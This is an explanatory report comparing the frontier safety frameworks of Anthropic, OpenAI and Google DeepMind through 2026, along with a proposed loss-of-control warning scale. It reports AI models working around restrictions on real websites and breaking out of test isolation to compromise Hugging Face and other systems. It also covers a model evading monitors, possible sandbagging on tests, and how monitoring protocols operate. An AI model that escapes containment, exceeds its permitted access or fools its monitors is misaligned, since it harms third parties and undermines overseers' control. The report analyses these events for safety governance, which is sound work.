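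In the August report, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed acceleration by a factor of less than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly improvement of 9^1.97, or about 76, against the 81 needed. Any estimate of AI progress is probably less precise than that. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

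METR also interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided between mid-August and late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks in filings ahead of its initial public offering. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this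 uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the 10 November statement was about the overall trend rather than a single model.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for the same reason that nuclear operators declare an emergency before radioactive material is released. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. This matters because the promises to delay apply only if a highly capable model exists or, in the case of the first promise, is imminent.

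One of the planned measures already under way was to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison of an automated system with the bounties run since April. Anthropic has not stated a procedure for declaring that the threshold is no longer met, even though a rate of progress, unlike a model's abilities, can easily fall.

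### Precautions that changed while the ASLs did not

A company's safeguards can be weaker than its ASL implies, just as a laboratory's can be weaker than its biosafety level implies when an air filter fails. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and raised its past estimate of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

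Precautions can also become stricter without a change of level. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

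No ASL could have triggered this decision, because hacking is not one of the policy's four thresholds. thezvi calls that omission odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to count. Anthropic widened access again about two months later, once it had a different way to limit the risk. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

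Anthropic (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension resembles an alert measure much more than an ASL does, because it responded to recent events and restricted a whole activity, whichever model staff were testing. However, tests without live internet access may reveal less about how a model will behave once it has that access again.

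## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and the Astra decision of August 2026

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds for its models, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, so it was pausing some of its own work on the model.

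### From four risk ratings to two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a scorecard. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. They did this both before and after safeguards were applied. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

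In the notation used earlier, the first rating was h(x), a hazard classification of model x. The second was r(x, s), which also depended on the safeguards s, so better filters could lower it without changing what the model could do. A report that a model was "high risk" was ambiguous unless it specified which column of the scorecard the rating came from.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses High and Critical to rate only a model's capabilities, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards in a separate report. The company dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in the work. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model once it judged the safeguards good enough, because the first version's medium-risk limit applied to the rating after safeguards. The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported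 that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate precautions.

The 2025 version sets a vague standard for safeguards, requiring that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that this phrase could apply to any dangerous level of capability and so conveys very little.

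### What the framework tracks

The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could plausibly lead to such harm. In the table, an exploit is a working method of attack through a software flaw.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
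| Cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | As much benefit as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

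OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a category, because it decided that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The policy's list of risks includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, which is related to persuasion. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's approach.

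A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes a High standard but not yet a Critical one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

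The procedure for deciding has four main steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.
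3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The group weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not settle the matter. This is sensible when the tests are imperfect, but everyone with a formal say works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Who does the work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

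### The clause on rival releases

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

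The case for this clause depends on whether a rival's release makes OpenAI's safeguards less useful. It may do so for misuse, because if a criminal can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm and still inconveniences legitimate users.

The argument is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's model has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe in this way and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

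1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 5.95%.

If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own risk doubles to 2%, the total becomes

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%.

The increase is 0.95 percentage points, compared with one point if there were no rival, so the rival's carelessness barely reduces the risk added by OpenAI's own. The clause nevertheless covers both kinds of risk.

Staying more protective than the rival keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. However, if several companies had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. As with Anthropic's promise to delay, which can end when a competitor catches up, the requirements may loosen just as the world becomes more dangerous. OpenAI did not use this clause to justify releasing Astra; it argued that its own safeguards were sufficient.

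### July and August 2026

The Astra finding came a few weeks after a serious security incident that did not involve Astra. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its other models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

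OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the Astra finding on 7 August. The company had reached it the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the higher level, as Anthropic had done when it activated ASL-3 in 2025.

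The table lists what followed, grouped by cause as far as OpenAI's accounts allow. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters for work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
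| Between the incident and 18 August | Paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and began isolating workloads and networks more strictly | Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Astra finding |
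| By 18 August | Required monitoring of all RL training and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident |
| Still in force on 18 August | Held back its largest planned frontier RL run | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Leadership's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |

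OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen the training infrastructure. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had given both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for the slowdown. Some of the paused training was Astra's, which makes the two causes harder to separate.

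OpenAI held back the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. The reason is less certain here, since either event could have justified both steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

The finding therefore explains the measures aimed at Astra, but not the whole slowdown. Without the incident, OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra and left more of its other training running. It would probably have introduced most of the stronger isolation and monitoring even without the finding, because it had already seen models break out.

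### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. For a Critical model, the framework actually calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. On 18 August, some Astra training and tests were still running under the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused.

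This has two possible defenses. First, the halt strictly applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached that level. Second, the rule lets development continue once the standard exists, and OpenAI was writing and applying its new requirements in those weeks. It had much stricter controls in place by the time it designated Astra as Critical.

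Outsiders could not check OpenAI's controls against a standard written in advance. Staff at a nuclear plant know before an emergency what they must do in each class of emergency. OpenAI worked out many of its requirements after the July incident, when it already had strong reasons not to delay, and then judged for itself whether it had met them. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

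The April 2025 version still appears to be current in December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The long-term aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

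### The 30-minute rule

In the expanded monitoring, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity.

If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach. Uncertainty about Astra's abilities similarly led to stricter safeguards.

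Taking the two periods one after the other, and assuming that staff pause the activity immediately, the response takes up to

d + a = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour.

Whether that is fast enough depends on L, the time before acting stops being useful. In supervised tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw in a hardened operating system, and 29 hours to attack a browser successfully for the first time. An hour is short compared with these times, but it could be far too long if the model already has a working exploit or if the monitors are slow to detect anything.

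OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Unlike a pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The 30-minute rule is closer to an alert procedure than the Critical label is, because it has a trigger, a time limit and named teams with a specific duty. It applies to one activity at a time on OpenAI's own systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported on 18 November that the company had since extended monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

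### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the company's first model to do so. The main evidence came from tests on real software, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, while experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. It first succeeded on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, but after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

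Standard benchmarks were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data, so it built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

Some of the evidence pointed away from Critical. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to decide how much a few striking successes showed about other hardened systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

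Astra's classification was different in each category. In the order biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, it was

h(Astra) = (High, Critical, below High).

The biological rating was also precautionary. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four High tests, two of which OpenAI was considering retiring because models now do so well on them. On 22 September the company released two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. They received the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts rather than the full set used for Astra.

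### The terms of release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding. The Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards report but withheld some details, including those that might help attackers.

OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders use such exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

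OpenAI also extended misalignment monitoring to most outside uses of Astra that involve tools. The monitors can automatically pause or end a task, but harmful actions may occur before they intervene. For some requests through OpenAI's API, they can raise an alert but cannot pause the task.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was less likely to break out than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based partly on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attacked off-limits systems in about 55% of especially difficult tasks, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. This weakens the case for release somewhat, because monitoring was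 meant to catch misbehavior that training had not prevented.

By the time of the release, OpenAI had lifted the two-week pause, restarted the large RL run and ended the delay to Astra. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The stricter isolation and monitoring continued, and advanced cyber access remained limited.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it raised Astra's classification from possibly Critical to Critical. The two decisions were consistent because the restart depended on the safeguards being ready, while the classification depended on the model's abilities. But someone who read the classification as an alert state would have thought that OpenAI was becoming more restrictive that week, when in some respects it was relaxing its restrictions.

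### How far one company's threshold reaches

The August decision is good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI imposed new restrictions within days of the test results, announced them before it was certain, and accepted delays to an important product. A written threshold probably made this easier, since staff could point to an existing rule instead of having to argue that hacking ability was a reason to slow down. However, the July incident had just made the danger obvious, so the case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to test results alone.

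The restrictions applied only to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Both companies were slowing some releases or limiting them at first to selected partners, but neither was stopping development.

This matters more for some purposes than for others. Stricter isolation makes it less likely that Astra will break out of OpenAI's network, whatever other companies do. Delaying the arrival of a dangerous ability is different. Suppose OpenAI delays a release by k weeks and its nearest rival is m weeks behind. The public then gets access to that level of ability later by

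min(k, m) weeks.

If OpenAI waits four weeks and the rival is one week behind, the ability arrives only one week later. If the rival has already released an equivalent model, the delay does not postpone the ability at all. The calculation assumes that the rival does not change its plans, although a public pause might lead it to wait or to hurry.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. When models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical, so the rules for developing Critical models did not yet apply. The harm occurred during a test with reduced safeguards, before any question of releasing those models. A threshold based on ability can miss this kind of danger, which also depends on how well staff have isolated the test and how the model behaves when it gets stuck. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the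 current Preparedness Framework".

As part of that approach, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The evaluations came too late to affect OpenAI's original decision to release Astra, made more than ten weeks earlier. The company's October policy paper also argued that slowing development enough for safety to keep pace would require developers to act collectively and governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor their work.

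## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and their alert thresholds

Critical capability levels (CCLs) are the main capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's frontier safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reaches a CCL could enable severe harm unless someone adds safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that tests can detect when a model is nearing a dangerous ability. An alert threshold describes one model's results, so it is not an alert state, despite its name. Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024, and Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, as the latest.

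### The critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for misalignment and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). In each area, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the critical capability level (CCL) as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

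| CCL | A model reaches it when it | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with similar harm | 2+ |
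| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| ML R&D automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

For the cyber CCL, "added" harm means harm beyond what attackers could do in a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the CCL even if rival chatbots already offer the same help. The automation CCL is less clear, because "any" team could mean at least one team or every team, which would be a much higher bar. The acceleration CCL is in the past tense, so Google could not declare it met based on a forecast, which is how Anthropic declared its own R&D threshold met in November 2026.

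Version 3.1 added two tracked capability levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. The CBRN TCL closely resembles the CBRN CCL but covers a lower level of harm. A model reaches the other TCL, for stealth and situational awareness, when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from the model's use inside the company.

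A TCL marks a lesser danger that needs its own response, while an alert threshold gives advance notice of a CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of GovAI, welcomes the TCLs because they start safeguards earlier. But it calls the stealth definition vague and points out that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. OpenAI's framework does set figures for severe harm.

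### Security levels and the remaining risk

The security levels follow a scale from RAND that matches defences to the kind of attacker they should stop. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures. Level 2+ is Google's own variant, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups and may include background checks and round-the-clock incident response. At Level 3, Google may also prevent any one person from accessing a model's weights on their own. At Level 4, it may isolate the weights further and add protection for data centres.

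Google sets the security levels by weighing the risk of theft against the drawbacks of preventing it. It accepts that state hackers might want a model that has reached the cyber CCL, but still recommends only Level 2+ because it expects automated defences and changes in society to limit the damage from a theft, and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

Once staff have assessed a model, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model below every CCL and TCL passes automatically. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it outside the company. For the ML R&D and misalignment thresholds, Google must also make this judgment before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI is working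 towards for its training runs.

Security is a flexible condition for further development as well as release. Google can reach the recommended level, decide that its existing security is adequate (for example, because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere), or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A model at a CCL could therefore have weaker security than the table recommends without Google breaching the framework.

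When deciding whether to release a model, Google can also consider whether another company's model is equally capable and less well guarded, since releasing Google's model would then add little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause but must publicly announce when it uses it, which Google's framework does not require.

Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" but does not identify it. The GovAI assessment objects that outsiders cannot tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that Google may consult outside experts but does not commit to when, or to what they would see. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. This is unavoidable with current tests, but it makes it more important for outsiders to know who makes the judgement.

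### From a test score to a response plan

The testing process has five main steps:

1. Google decides whether a model needs a full assessment. A new frontier model gets one before its first release outside the company, although Google can skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version gets one only if its abilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.
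2. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities needed in specific threat scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that people are likely to use with it.
3. They compare the results with the alert threshold. This can be a test score, but it may also draw on expert judgement and other information.
4. If the model has reached the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, with outside experts if needed.
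5. Google draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan can include changing the alert threshold.

Reaching the alert threshold prompts a closer look at a model, much as an Alert does at a US nuclear plant, but the model has not necessarily reached the CCL. Unlike the plant's operator, Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific safeguards, because it cannot always predict what future models will need.

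Raising the alert threshold after a model reaches it can be reasonable if the test turns out to be easier than the real task, though it may look like a way to avoid further alerts. But Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than CCLs. If a model reaches one and is still far from the CCL, the test was a poor guide, and a harder test would be a better remedy than a higher threshold.

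### How much warning the margin gives

Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL a safety buffer. It should be wide enough that a model just below the alert threshold at one assessment will still be below the CCL at the next. Let c be the test score that corresponds to the CCL, u the alert threshold, v the rate at which scores rise, and T the time between assessments. The buffer is wide enough if

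c − u ≥ vT.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the CCL corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and assessments are three months apart. The buffer has to be at least 15 points, so the alert threshold can be no higher than 65. A model that scores 64 today would reach 79 by the next assessment, just under the CCL.

If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the same model would reach 94, passing both the alert threshold and the CCL between assessments without warning. Google's remedy is to test more often or change the alert threshold when progress speeds up. In this example, testing every six weeks would be enough, since the model would gain 10 × 1.5 = 15 points between tests. But this works only if staff notice the faster progress in time.

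Google also checks for sudden jumps in ability after each round of post-training, a late stage of training. Staff test various versions of the model for large gains, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter versions of the dangerous-ability tests. In the 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind similarly promised to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability over earlier ones. These checks should catch most jumps before a public release.

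The alert thresholds give less protection inside the company, because a model gains its abilities in training but a full assessment is not due until the first outside release. This gap matters more for models that might act against their developer's wishes than for weapons and manipulation, where the main danger comes from outside users. The OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so during internal tests.

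The buffer must also allow for error in the tests. The CCLs describe harm in the world, so c is an estimate. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make it look further from the CCL than it is. If the score could be too low by e points, the buffer needs to be at least vT + e.

### The cyber alert threshold in two Gemini models

At least two Gemini models have reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift without reaching the CCL. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the tests for the earlier one. To measure uplift, staff used a "key skills" benchmark of eight challenges that covered scouting a target, building tools, using tools, and avoiding detection. They used separate hacking exercises, from undergraduate to professional level, mainly to see what the model could do on its own. Google found that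 the model had reached neither the uplift CCL nor a separate CCL for autonomous hacking.

Both findings can be right, because a model may be good at each skill separately and still not help real attackers enough to add severe harm. For instance, the attackers may already have good tools and lack something else. The alert was a signal for Google to investigate that question, which the benchmark results alone could not settle.

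With only eight challenges, luck also affects the result. Suppose the alert threshold were five out of eight, and a model had an independent 70% chance of solving each challenge. It would solve 5.6 on average, which is above the threshold, but would still fall short in about 19% of single runs. Repeated attempts or a lower threshold would make a miss less likely, though a lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

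The later case is Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) called it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, reported in an analysis also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the model had stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold, but not the CCL. Google kept its safeguards active.

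The CCL had thus still not been reached in February 2026, months after Google first recorded an alert. The first alert could still have been correct, because an alert means only that a model may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future. The CCL's definition may also have changed in the meantime. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced sharper CCL definitions in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework no longer has a separate CCL for autonomous hacking.

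### Gemini 4

Google first gave its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) on 30 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, mainly found that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and that some parts of the work were becoming automated but people were still involved. Taken at face value, the first finding puts Argon below the acceleration CCL, and the second puts it below full automation.

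The Argon report also partly addresses the criticism about outside scrutiny. It covers independent external tests for CBRN threats, cyberattacks and manipulation, and includes an assessment of whether the model recognised CBRN tests or deliberately underperformed on them. This is a clear improvement on early 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Critics said the omission broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025).

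On 28 October, four weeks after the Argon announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a model stronger than Argon, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google released it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Under the framework, Carbon counts as a version of the same model if its basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run as Argon's. If so, it needed a full new assessment only if Google judged its gains large enough to matter.

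### An alert about one model

Like a hurricane watch, an alert threshold warns that something worse may follow. Google's response plans are also meant to prepare for future models, so an alert about one model can affect work on the next. But forecasters issue a watch a set time ahead and end it when the danger passes, while Google's alert has no set lead time or expiry date. The finding about Gemini 3.1 Pro remains true regardless of how dangerous the following months are.

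Later models will usually be at least as capable, so most of them will also reach the threshold. Unless Google raises the threshold or changes the test, the alert will stay on, like the permanent yellow of the US terrorism alerts. Staff can still learn from how far each model exceeds the threshold.

The alert also does not set a company-wide state at Google. It does not automatically restrict the company's other models, pause training or change how every team works. It also places no duty on other developers, whose findings may differ. For example, Google's October finding on Argon and Anthropic's November announcement on automated R&D are compatible because they concern different companies' work and use different definitions.

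### Safeguards that depend on other developers

Google acknowledges in the framework that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It applies the same reasoning to the security levels, and says the whole field must adopt Level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic made a similar collective-action argument when it dropped its promise to stop.

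The effect is easy to see for misuse. Suppose a criminal tries three equally capable models, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving dangerous help. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

If Google improves its safeguards so that its model's chance of helping falls to 1%, the total falls to about 10.7%. If one of the other two models is poorly guarded and has a 90% chance of helping, the same improvement reduces the total only from about 91.0% to 90.6%. The benefit of Google's improvement therefore drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.4.

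The framework gives Google no way to get other developers to follow it. If one of Google's models reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments. This may include test results and its plans for safeguards. Google may also inform other outside organisations. The framework does not specify how governments or these organisations should respond.

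## Warning levels and escalation rules proposed for AI as a whole

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed warning levels and escalation rules that reach beyond any one AI developer, though none of the proposals is a complete series of alert levels. A warning level grades how worrying a situation is. An escalation rule determines which incidents must be reported to a higher authority, such as a national government. Most of the proposals concern loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, limit or shut down an AI system.

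### Six levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed a colour-coded scale for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They borrowed a method called indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to detect threats in preparation. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The IST scale has seven indicators:

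- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or working on the people who operate the system.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond set limits.
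- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over time in use.

The level depends on where these behaviours appear, how often, and in what combinations.

| Level | Label | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
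| 1 (green) | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (yellow) | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 (orange) | High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 (red) | Severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
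| 5 (black) | Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

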